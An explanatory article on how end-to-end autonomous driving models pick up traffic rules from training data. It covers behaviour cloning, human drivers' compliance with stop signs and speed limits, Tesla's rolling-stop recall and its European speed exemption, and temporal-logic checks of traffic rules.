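# Teaching Road Rules and Good Driving to End-to-End Driving Models Through Training Data

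## What does an end-to-end driving model learn from?

In end-to-end driving, one trained neural network turns sensor input, mostly camera images, into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. The approach dates from the late 1980s, when the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau trained a network called ALVINN to steer from pictures of the road. The chip maker NVIDIA revived the idea in the 2010s with a larger network, PilotNet, and carmakers now build on it. Such a network learns mainly from recordings of people driving, and it learns traffic rules, like everything else, as patterns in those recordings.

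### Rules in code and rules in data

In the older, modular design, separate programs detect objects and traffic lights, locate the car, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and convert the path into control commands. To make the car stop at red lights, an engineer writes a rule into the planner that ends the path at the stop line if the light for the car's lane is red and the car can still stop. Other engineers can read, test and change the rule. The car may still run a red light if the detector misses it, but the engineers can then work out which module failed.

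City driving is hard to program by hand because it requires so many instructions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), an overview of the shift away from hand-coded driving, treats the range of possible situations as effectively unlimited, which means engineers can spend years adding special cases and still miss some.

An end-to-end model has no planner in which to write an instruction such as "stop at a red light". According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), many current models do detect cars and map lanes internally, but they count as end-to-end because training couples these tasks to the final driving plan. A model may therefore represent a red light internally, but no line of code links "red" to "stop". According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test suite for obedience to signs, learned planners "do not explicitly encode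 traffic regulations in the training objective", so they comply implicitly or because a separate filter later removes unlawful paths.

Learned planners do not always outperform hand-written ones. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept the perception of UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model from 2023, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen outscored the learned planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. A newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result is stronger evidence against UniAD's planner than against learned planning in general. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, and the textbook planners received no traffic lights or signs as input, so the comparison does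 not test whether planners follow traffic law.

### One clip through training

Developers usually train these models by behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce what a driver did in each recorded situation. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, describes its inputs and targets in enough detail to follow one demonstration from input to target.

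Suppose the clip shows a driver approaching a stop sign at 10 metres per second and braking evenly to a halt over five seconds. The network receives five front-camera frames covering about half a second, the car's own speed and acceleration over the previous 1.6 seconds, and a simple map with goal points for the route. It needs the route because the same view can precede a left or a right turn. Codevilla (2019), in *On Building End-to-End Driving Models Through Imitation Learning*, addressed this ambiguity by giving the network a command such as "turn right at the next intersection" along with the image.

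The target is the path that the driver then took, stored as 50 small displacements of a tenth of a second each. In this example the displacements begin at about one metre, shrink almost to nothing and add up to 25 metres. The network outputs 50 displacements of its own, and the training program scores the difference. Leaving out refinements, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{i,t}\;\ell\big(\hat{\Delta}_{i,t},\,\Delta_{i,t}\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{i,t}},\qquad \hat{\Delta}_{i}=\pi_\theta(o_i,c_i).
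$$

Here:

- $N$ is the number of clips in the batch and $i$ picks out one of them.
- $T$ is the number of time steps (50 here) and $t$ picks out one step.
- $o_i$ is the sensor input with the recent motion of the car, and $c_i$ is the route information.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights.
- $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the displacement the driver actually made in step $t$, a pair of numbers (forward and sideways), and $\hat{\Delta}_{i,t}$ is the network's prediction of it.
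- $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the gap between the two, for instance the squared distance.
- $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a real time step and 0 for padding at the end of a short clip.

Sudhakar and colleagues add a second penalty, for putting the acceleration or heading in the wrong bracket, and average it the same way.

The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many batches of clips.

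The loss formula has no term for signs, stop lines or laws. If the driver stopped exactly at the line, plans that stop half a metre before it and half a metre past it can have the same loss, although only the second is an offence. The loss is also an average over footage that is mostly steady cruising, so the few seconds in which a rule matters make up a small part of it.

### What a recorded stop leaves out

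The stop-sign clip shows the network what the driver did, when and where, but not why. The driver may have stopped for the sign, for a pedestrian, for a van on the crossing road, or to let out a passenger, and the 50 displacements could be identical in every case. Sudhakar and colleagues similarly point out that copying the path does not by itself identify which traffic light or stop line governed the action.

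More clips help with this. Over thousands of stops, the pedestrians and vans change while the sign stays, so "cars come to rest near this sign" becomes the pattern that best predicts the recordings. A cloned driver can learn a rule this way. But if some other cue nearly always appears with the sign, the network can rely on that cue instead (a shortcut), and if the recorded drivers tend to roll through, the network learns to roll through too.

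Prohibitions are harder to learn from recorded driving. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a junction with a green light, a no-right-turn sign and a lane that leads only straight on. A driver who goes straight is obeying the law, but would drive the same way if right turns were allowed and they didn't want to make one. Ten thousand clips like this show that right turns are rare there, but not that they are forbidden, so a route command to turn right may be enough to override the pattern.

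Traffic lights and signs are common in driving data. Zhang and colleagues found at least one in 59.1% of the training scenes of nuScenes, a standard research dataset, and in 65.1% of the test scenes of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark. But public datasets seldom label them, let alone record which lane each one governs.

### Drift away from the recordings

Behaviour cloning treats each prediction as a separate problem, but on the road each action changes what the cameras show next. Codevilla explains that when the network makes a small error, the car ends up slightly outside the situations in the recordings. Human drivers rarely make that error, so the data contain few examples of how to correct it. The network's next prediction is therefore less reliable, and the car moves further from the recorded situations.

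A car approaching a stop sign, for example, might brake a little late and reach the line at 3 metres per second. Careful drivers almost never reach the line that fast, so the network has few examples showing whether to brake hard, stop across the line or carry on through.

One remedy is to put the corrections into the data. Codevilla added artificial disturbances to the steering while a person drove. In one recorded fragment, the car drifts right for about a second and the driver steers back over the next second and a half. Only the driver's steering signal goes into the training set. Other methods alter recorded paths, or ask an expert what to do in situations that the trained model reaches. These methods work well for lane keeping but are less suited to traffic rules, because somebody has to overrun a stop line to record a recovery from it. That is a reason to do such work in simulation.

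### Two ways to test the result

Drift can appear only in a closed-loop test, in which the model drives in a simulator or on a road and has to continue from wherever its earlier actions have put it. These tests take hours per model, and their results vary between runs. An open-loop test is quick and repeatable, but it can't reveal drift because it compares the model's plan with a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next.

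A model's error on recorded driving can be a poor guide to how well it drives. Codevilla compared two models with similar errors on recorded steering; in simulation, one crashed in every trial and the other drove successfully. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results for seven models to compare the average distance between planned and recorded paths with a closed-loop driving score. If lower error reliably meant better driving, the rank correlation would be near −1. It was −0.36, statistically indistinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

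The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though over only eight models. It is still based on a single plan that can't change the scene, but it measures things such as collisions and progress rather than resemblance to the driver's path. The version used in that comparison has no component for lights or signs, so the correlation is evidence about general driving ability, not about obeying traffic rules.

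### Models that have also read about driving

A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and it outputs driving actions, sometimes with written reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as $a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$. The input $x$ combines camera images, the state of the car and text; $F$ is the pretrained network with weights $\theta$; and $H$ converts the network's internal representation into the action $a_t$ at time $t$. That action can be a list of waypoints, control values or words. Some designs do everything in one network, while others use the large network for slow reasoning that guides a faster planner.

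These models are attractive for teaching traffic rules because their pretraining text presumably includes a good deal about stop signs, and developers can put a rule in the prompt. But driving by a rule is a different ability from stating it, and still depends on driving data. The baseline version of the Qualcomm model, which is of this type, was trained on paths alone and had a 7.3% rate of overshooting the stop line at red lights in an open-loop test. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between language-level reasoning and precise control as an unsolved problem, along with invented facts and slow responses.

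According to the same survey, developers now train on data from real driving (recorded by test fleets, customers' cars and roadside sensors), simulators and generative models. One recent dataset has 310,895 clips, while another has only 4,021, chosen for their difficulty. Xu and colleagues argue that choosing valuable scenes now matters more than collecting more footage. They regard imitation as a way to train a competent initial model, limited by imperfect demonstrators, drift and the rarity of dangerous events. Developers can then refine that model with reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a numerical reward, or have it practise in a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will unfold. Diffusion models, which turn random noise step by step into a path, can propose several reasonable paths for one scene.

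### Law, custom and quality

All these methods need somebody to decide what the model should learn, and "good driving" covers at least three things.

The written law requires a full stop at a stop sign, no matter how many drivers in the recordings roll through. Demonstrations are useful evidence of how people apply the law, but they don't change what it requires.

Local custom is whatever drivers in a place actually do, so recordings of their driving are the authority on it. Examples include how small a gap drivers accept at a roundabout and whether they let merging cars in one at a time. A model can copy these customs faithfully and still be wrong in the next city. Xu and colleagues list driving habits, separately from rules and signage, among the regional differences that disrupt a model's planning when it is used in a new place.

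Driving quality (braking smoothly, giving a cyclist more room than the law requires, letting a bus pull out) is a matter of degree. Each demonstration is a single example without a quality rating, so a developer teaching good driving needs either consistently good drivers or a way to rank drives.

Law, local custom and smoothness can conflict at a single junction. Take a stop sign with a clear view and no traffic, where half the local drivers stop fully and half roll over the line at 2 metres per second. The law requires a full stop, custom is split, and rolling is, if anything, smoother. Behaviour cloning cannot choose between these standards. If nothing in the input separates the two groups of drivers and the penalty is the squared distance, the average of the recordings minimises the loss. The model therefore plans to cross the line at 1 metre per second, which is unlawful and which none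 of the drivers did. A diffusion model that learnt the same clips accurately would stop about half the time instead of averaging them.

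## Do human drivers obey the rules the model should learn?

Real drivers may stop far less often than in that example, where half did. In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a person's supervision. In version 12, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end model. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said during the drive that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted on it.

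### Stop signs

The 0.5% figure is a company's claim, and it is unclear what it measures. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first puts the share at barely 5%, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. That could be very different from the share of stops that are complete. Suppose a driver stops fully at 60% of signs, independently each time. The chance of ten full stops in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Almost no such driver would count as someone who always stops, but most of the recorded stops, which are what a network trains on, would be lawful.

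Neither account gives the number of drivers, where they drove or what speed Tesla counted as zero. Musk and Elluswamy also had a reason to favour a low number, since they were using it to illustrate how federal rules constrain their software. An independent roadside count would need to set a speed threshold for "stopped", cover many junctions, and record separately whether anyone was crossing, because stopping for a truck doesn't show that a driver is obeying the sign.

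If the figure does describe individual stops, plain behaviour cloning is unlikely to teach a model to stop fully. At that rate, the averaged plan in the earlier stop-sign example would cross the line at 1.99 metres per second instead of 1, and the diffusion model would stop about once in 200 approaches. More footage of the same drivers would not help, because the proportion of full stops would stay the same.

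Training only on the full stops might not solve this, even though a million approaches would yield 5,000 of them. Those 5,000 are probably not typical approaches, because many drivers who stop completely do so for a car or pedestrian in their way. A network trained on these clips might learn to stop for traffic but still roll through empty junctions. To learn the rule, it needs examples of full stops with nobody around, which ordinary drivers provide least often.

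Kothari does not explain how Tesla did its special training. Adding clips of full stops, giving existing ones more weight or editing the paths would all fit Musk's description. The training had not fully worked by the day of the demonstration. At one junction, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line and continued without stopping.

### Speed limits

The evidence on speeding is better. In *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025) used the sensors on Waymo's driverless taxis to survey the speeds of surrounding traffic. All three work for Waymo, whose cars keep to the limit, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to judge it.

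Researchers measured the speed of human-driven vehicles in Phoenix and San Francisco on two consecutive dry weekdays in September 2024. They counted only vehicles coming toward the taxi taking the measurements, since a taxi that kept to the limit could slow the traffic behind it. They also included only straight stretches of surface street with free-flowing traffic. Across more than a million passes along road segments, 33% to 49% of drivers were speeding, depending on the city and type of road. The 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed, was 3.6 to 7.2 mph above the limit.

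These percentages apply to open roads. Far fewer drivers can speed in congestion, so the share of speeding in a whole training set would be lower. But clear roads show what speed drivers choose, and on these streets they chose to exceed the limit between a third and half of the time.

Drivers may also pay less attention to speed limit signs than they are supposed to. Campolettano and colleagues cite a study by Hu and Cicchino, who are not Waymo researchers, of Boston's 2017 cut in its default limit from 30 to 25 mph. Compared with Providence, where the limit did not change, the odds of a vehicle exceeding the limit fell by only 3%, although the odds of going more than 10 mph over fell by 29%. If most drivers choose their speed from the width and layout of the street, copying them would do little to teach a network to read the sign. The network would drive at the local speed and look competent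 until it reached a street where the posted limit doesn't match the layout.

### A rolling stop written in code

Tesla's best-known trouble with stop signs did not come from copying drivers. In October 2020, almost three years before the version 12 demonstration, the company released a function named "rolling stop" to its early FSD testers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing by Tesla with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lays out how the function worked. It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) without first halting. Seven conditions had to hold:

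- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car made a full stop. Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 cars (NHTSA, 2022), and Tesla carried it out with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from the behaviour, and Musk responded on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

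The engineers deliberately imitated a human custom, and fairly carefully, since a person who rolls through a stop sign does not necessarily check seven things. The regulator still treated the rolling stop as a safety defect, which suggests that it would be no more lenient towards a learnt one, however many drivers do the same.

Fortune (2023) reported that a wider recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars, with faults that included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits. Both recalls came before version 12, and Musk said that version 11 still had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, so neither recall is good evidence about habits learned from training data.

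The 2022 case does show that a programmed habit is much easier to remove than a learnt one. Tesla knew which function produced the rolling stop and switched it off. Had a network learnt to roll from millions of clips, the company would have had to change the data, retrain the network and test it at many junctions, because reading the weights would not have shown whether the habit had gone or whether anything else had changed.

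### Choosing whom to copy

A developer who doesn't trust ordinary drivers to provide good training data can hire trained ones. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of evidence the company prepared for European regulators, describes a programme called "Golden Manual Data Collection", in which trained operators drive by hand to produce labelled, high-quality data for the end-to-end model. According to the dashboard, they had driven 1,953,566 miles in Europe, including 201,507 in Germany, 182,600 in the United Kingdom and 37,772 in Finland.

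Hired drivers can follow instructions that customers never receive, such as to stop fully at empty junctions and hold the limit on clear roads. This would supply clips that ordinary traffic lacks. But hired drivers are expensive, and two million miles is small compared with the distance driven by millions of customers' cars, which Musk described as the source of version 12's training video. Rare events will mostly appear in the customers' footage. A developer might therefore use hired drivers to set the style and customers' footage to cover unusual situations, but that footage would also contain the customers' habits.

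In its description of the programme, Tesla does not say what standard the operators drive to, whether they may exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic, or how much weight their miles get in training compared with everyone else's. Elsewhere in the dashboard, it describes the network as learning to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". A smooth, alert driver could fit that description while going 5 mph over the limit.

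The same problem affects the cheaper approach of scoring customers and copying those with the best scores. When Tesla compares FSD with manual driving, its measures include automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration, sharp cornering and use of indicators. A score built from these would identify calm drivers, but it would not penalise somebody who rolls gently through every stop sign, and it might favour them over a driver who brakes firmly to a halt. To identify lawful drivers, the score would need a rule check, which is a computer test of whether each drive satisfied a given traffic rule.

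Companies can also discard or relabel individual clips, so the choice depends on the people who review them and the instructions they are given. TechSpot describes an office in Utah where hundreds of workers tag footage of routine driving and serious failures from Tesla's cars. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises an investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed 17 current and former labelling workers. In the passage that Quartz reprinted, seven of them describe a relaxed attitude to some road rules, and some recall instructions to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs. One former worker understood the aim to be a car that would "drive like a human would".

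This is an allegation, and the worker was guessing at the motive. It is also unclear whether the instruction covered all labelling or one project, and whether it changed how any released version drove. But the example shows that reviewers can remove a rule from the data as easily as they can add one, and that nobody outside the company could tell from the finished network whether they had.

It is equally hard to establish whether Tesla removes speeding clips. Sherwood News presumes that it does not, because Tesla's cars speed, but Tesla did not answer the outlet's questions. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because Tesla has separate settings that let its cars exceed the limit, and these could cause speeding even if the company trained on lawful clips.

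### Should a car keep up with speeding traffic?

Tesla gave way to the regulator on stop signs but asked for an exception on speed. A United Nations regulation, R171, governs driver-assistance systems in Europe, and Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval rules allows exemptions for technology that does not fit the existing requirements. In exemption request 5, Tesla asked that FSD be allowed to raise its maximum speed in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the detected speed limit. The Dutch regulator, RDW, granted a provisional national approval in April 2026.

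European cars have had two functions that can take them over the limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's maximum speed according to what the cameras detect, which can include the speed of other vehicles. Request 5 covers this kind of behaviour. Speed Offset is a percentage that the driver sets in advance. In September 2026 the European Transport Safety Council asked the EU to reject Speed Offset and any use of other cars' speed to set the maximum. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports that the council argued that R171 expressly forbids a preset margin above the limit and that the exemption did not cover Speed Offset. The council did not object to using road layout or markings to work out the limit.

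According to UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe*, RDW has since approved a Tesla update that cuts the largest permitted offset from 50% to 10% and resets it to zero whenever the car starts. In a 30 km/h zone, the highest setting falls from 45 to 33 km/h. Like the rolling stop, the offset was a programmed setting, so Tesla could change it without training a network to drive more slowly.

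#### The argument for matching traffic

Tesla's safety argument concerns cars that misread the speed limit. If the system misreads a 100 km/h limit as 60, a car that obeys it becomes an obstacle, and the speed of surrounding traffic is a useful sign of the error. This is a good argument for using other cars' speed to help estimate the limit, but a weaker one for exceeding a limit that the system has read correctly.

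A Tesla owner writing for Electrek went further. He thought an autonomous system should be able to exceed the limit within reason, as people do, even though his article complained about how his own car handles speed. He said nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 while everyone around it does 60. Matching traffic is partly a matter of convenience, but a large difference in speed also leads to tailgating and overtaking, and the drivers behind will not slow down just because the car in front is obeying the limit.

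#### The argument for keeping to the limit

Campolettano and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone complied. They used a published model in which the relative rate of crashes after a change in average traffic speed is

$$
\lambda = e^{\beta(\mu'-\mu)},
$$

where $\mu$ is the old average speed in km/h, $\mu'$ is the new one, and $\beta$ is a coefficient fitted to crash data, 0.08 for fatal crashes. A fall of 5 km/h gives $e^{-0.4}\approx 0.67$, or a third fewer fatal crashes. A rise of 5 km/h gives about 1.49, or half as many again. For the study they applied a refined version to the whole spread of speeds, replacing the human drivers' distribution with that of Waymo's cars. The model predicted 27% to 43% fewer deaths depending on the road, which they converted into 82 lives a year, 75 of them in the Phoenix area.

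The prediction of lives saved assumes that every driver in the city complies, so a few lawful robotaxis would save far fewer. The model also assigns a risk to each speed without accounting for the difference between a car's speed and that of the cars around it, so it can't rule out the danger that worries Tesla, a slow car among fast ones. But it does make speeding hard to defend as a general policy for a large fleet, since a large fleet affects the average speed.

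Another objection applies when cars set their speed by the traffic around them. Human speeders at least have some sense of what they can get away with. If many cars raise their maximum speed because nearby cars are going faster, and some of those nearby cars run the same software, the posted limit stops constraining any of them. A fleet that keeps to the limit instead slows the vehicles behind it. In a letter quoted by Just Auto, the Swedish Transport Administration warned that letting automated systems routinely exceed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation".

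#### What Study 8 measured

To support request 5, Tesla offered an analysis called Study 8. Tesla randomly selected 708 samples from its European engineering fleet, drawing only from those that met three conditions: at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind, the system had already raised its speed ceiling above the limit it had determined, and the car was exceeding that limit. Tesla then dropped the samples below 25 km/h, which left 680.

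In 668 of these, about 98%, the car was going no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. In the other 12 it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. This is decent evidence for the narrow claim that when Tesla's system exceeds its detected limit in traffic, it is seldom the fastest vehicle nearby. If the network or its speed ceiling had overshot wildly, the car would have been outpacing the traffic in these data.

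But Study 8 sampled only moments when the car was over the detected limit, so it cannot show how often that happens. *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026), a German news report on the dashboard's public release, says FSD drives at or below the speed of surrounding traffic 98% of the time, but the figure covers only those sampled moments. The study also leaves out empty roads, where speeding cannot be excused as keeping up with traffic.

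In all 668 samples, the car was above the detected limit but no faster than the median vehicle, so the median vehicle was above the detected limit too. Either the nearby drivers were speeding and the car was speeding too, or the system had the limit wrong and the traffic was lawful. Tesla favours the second explanation and concludes that the function corrects wrong limits without introducing excessive speeding. But the comparison with traffic does not show which explanation is correct. That would require checking each sample against the limit posted on that road.

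Errors in the other direction also occur. *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a test in Belgium in which the car often displayed a limit of 50 km/h in 30 km/h zones. Study 8 would miss a car doing 45 km/h there, because the system would not count it as speeding.

Some of the 98% may reflect road conditions more than the software. A car following another in a single lane cannot go faster than it for long, and where only one other vehicle is present, that vehicle's speed is both the median and the maximum. The samples also come from Tesla's engineering vehicles, not from customers who choose their own settings. Study 8 contains no crash outcomes, so it cannot establish that matching traffic is safer than keeping to the limit, which is the claim the exemption depends on. Testing that claim would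 require comparing similar trips with the function on and off, with speeds measured against posted limits, over enough driving to count crashes.

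## How can a traffic rule be written so that a computer can check it?

Developers need rule checks to filter training data, reward a model and test it. For example, *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for passing checks on parts of the UK Highway Code. *TrafficSignBench* has an automatic checker for each of its 34 signs. Whoever writes a check has to settle questions that the law leaves open, even for something as simple as a stop sign.

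### A stop sign, step by step

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) defines a check for whether a car obeys German stop signs. At every moment of a recording, the check needs the car's distance to the stop line, its speed, and whether a stop sign governs its lane. Sensors can supply the distance and speed. The information about the sign comes from a map that divides the road into short lane segments and lists the stop sign and stop line belonging to each. Without such a map, somebody has to label the recordings.

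The rule is that a car may cross the line at a stop sign only after standing still just before it for long enough, unless a working traffic light controls the junction. Maierhofer and colleagues define "just before" as less than 1 metre away, "still" as no more than 0.1 metres per second (to allow for measurement error) and "long enough" as 3 seconds. Users can change all three numbers. The German wording quoted in the paper requires only that the driver stop and give way, without giving a duration.

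Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if". With shortened names, the formula is

$$
\mathbf{G}\Big((\text{cross}\wedge\text{sign}\wedge\neg\text{light})\Rightarrow\mathbf{O}\big(\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(\text{near}\wedge\text{still})\big)\Big),\qquad \text{cross}=\text{near}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{near}.
$$

- $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $\Rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true".
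- $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means at every moment from now on, and $\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}$ means at every moment of the next 3 seconds.
- $\mathbf{O}$ ("once") means at some moment up to now.
- $\mathbf{X}$ ("next") means at the next reading.
- "Near" is true when the line is less than 1 metre ahead, so "cross" is true at the last reading before the car passes it.

The innermost part of the formula defines a proper stop as being near the line and still for 3 seconds. The $\mathbf{O}$ requires such a stop to have happened already, and the outer $\mathbf{G}$ applies the whole if-then statement to every moment of the recording.

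Here is an invented approach, with two readings a second:

| Time (s) | Distance to line (m) | Speed (m/s) | Near? | Still? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.85 | 3.0 | no | no |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.0 | no | no |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.0 | yes | yes |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 | yes | yes |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.0 | yes | yes |
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 | yes | yes |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 1.0 | yes | no |
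| 4.0 | −0.40 | 2.0 | no | no |

"Cross" becomes true at 3.5 seconds, so the program searches the earlier readings for a 3-second stop. The longest stop lasts 1.5 seconds, so the driver fails. The driver would pass if the required time were 1 second.

The formula also has two weaknesses that matter for bulk data. First, $\mathbf{O}$ covers everything since the start of the recording, so a driver who stopped properly at the previous junction would pass the check even after ignoring this one. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming one junction per recording, so a developer would have to cut long drives into recordings with one junction each. Second, the check can miss fast cars. With ten readings a second, a car travelling at 12 metres per second moves 1.2 metres between readings, so there may be no reading in the last metre before the line. "Near" is then never true, and the program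 registers no crossing and passes a driver who went through at speed.

### Grading a near miss

A pass or fail treats a driver who creeps over the line the same as one who speeds through. Signal temporal logic, a related notation, can produce a graded margin instead: a number that is positive when the driver satisfies the rule and grows more negative as the violation gets worse. Each condition becomes a number, "and" takes the smallest value, $\mathbf{G}$ takes the smallest value over its period, and $\mathbf{O}$ takes the largest value over the moments up to now. For the required stop, this gives

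$$
\rho=\max_{t'\le t}\;\min_{\tau\in[t',\,t'+T]}\;\min\big(0.1-v(\tau),\;d(\tau),\;1-d(\tau)\big),
$$

where $t$ is the moment of crossing, $t'$ is a possible start of the stop, $\tau$ runs over the $T$ seconds after it, $v$ is the speed and $d$ is the distance to the line.

With $T$ set to 1 second, the driver in the table scores +0.1. A driver who creeps through the last metre at 0.5 metres per second scores −0.4, and one who crosses at a steady 3 metres per second scores −2.9. An optimiser can use these scores to rank failures by how close they came to a stop. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) suggest in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that such scores could also help when a car has to relax a rule.

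But the grades can rank drivers badly. With $T$ at 3 seconds, the driver in the table scores −1.9, because every 3-second stretch of the trace includes a reading of at least 2 metres per second. A driver who creeps through the last metre at 0.3 metres per second takes just over 3 seconds and scores −0.2. The driver who never stopped therefore gets a much better grade than the one who stopped for a second and a half. This happens because the margin measures speed, while the first driver's mistake was stopping too briefly. Counting the seconds at a standstill would rank the two correctly.

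### From statute to formula

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, an earlier paper on German motorways by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, describes a four-step method. The researchers first collect everything relevant to a rule, including statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers who do not read logic can find mistakes. Next they define the conditions the rule needs, such as "in the same lane", and finally they combine these into a formula.

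*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 24 Chinese traffic laws from the driver's point of view, using conditions such as "a pedestrian with priority is ahead". Because the conditions do not refer to a particular map, the same check works at any junction in the simulator. *LawBreaker* then generates scenarios designed to make the car break each part of each law. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, broke 14 of the 24 laws. In one case it reached the line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and crossed on red.

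The yellow-light formula shows how a translator can add requirements that are not in the law. The law says that vehicles already past the line "can continue to pass". The formula turns this permission into a duty by using $\mathbf{F}$ ("finally", meaning at some later moment) to require that a car at the line be moving within two time steps. If the line is still ahead but within 3.5 metres (presumably metres, since the formula gives no unit), the car must almost stop within three steps. A car travelling at 11 metres per second needs about 15 metres to stop with firm braking of 4 metres per second squared, so it would fail the check without having done anything wrong. The German intersection check avoids this by requiring a stop at yellow only if the car can stop without braking harder than that.

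### What the checks found in recorded traffic

Running a check over human driving can reveal errors in the formula as well as violations by drivers. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their own definitions this way, and they point out that a violation rate near 100% probably means the formula is wrong.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways, against their motorway rules. Of these, 62.92% kept a safe distance throughout, 77.92% passed the speed check, and 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. Each recording lasted only several seconds, so longer ones would probably have shown more violations. The speed check also holds trucks to 80 km/h, so some of the vehicles that failed it may be trucks over that limit rather than cars over a posted one.

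The result for safe distance is striking because the check is lenient. It defines the minimum gap as

$$
d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_k^2}{2|a_k|}-\frac{v_p^2}{2|a_p|}+v_k t_d,
$$

where $v_k$ and $v_p$ are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, $a_k$ and $a_p$ are their hardest possible braking, and $t_d$ is the follower's reaction time. The paper uses 10 and 10.5 metres per second squared for braking and 0.3 seconds for reaction, which suits a computer better than a person. If both vehicles are travelling at 108 km/h, the required gap is only 11 metres. Changing the reaction time to 1 second raises it to 32 metres. Drivers who failed the lenient version must have been very close to the vehicle in front or closing on it quickly.

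At two German intersections with signs, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule. This figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the sign, so it can't be compared directly with Tesla's much less favorable claim about American drivers. An if-then rule counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false, so every car that never passed the stop sign counts as compliant. Maierhofer and colleagues say that most of the vehicles never passed it. If fewer than half did and about 10% of all vehicles failed, then more than a fifth of those that passed the sign broke the rule, and possibly far more. They attribute the failures to cars rolling through slowly or stopping on or just after the line.

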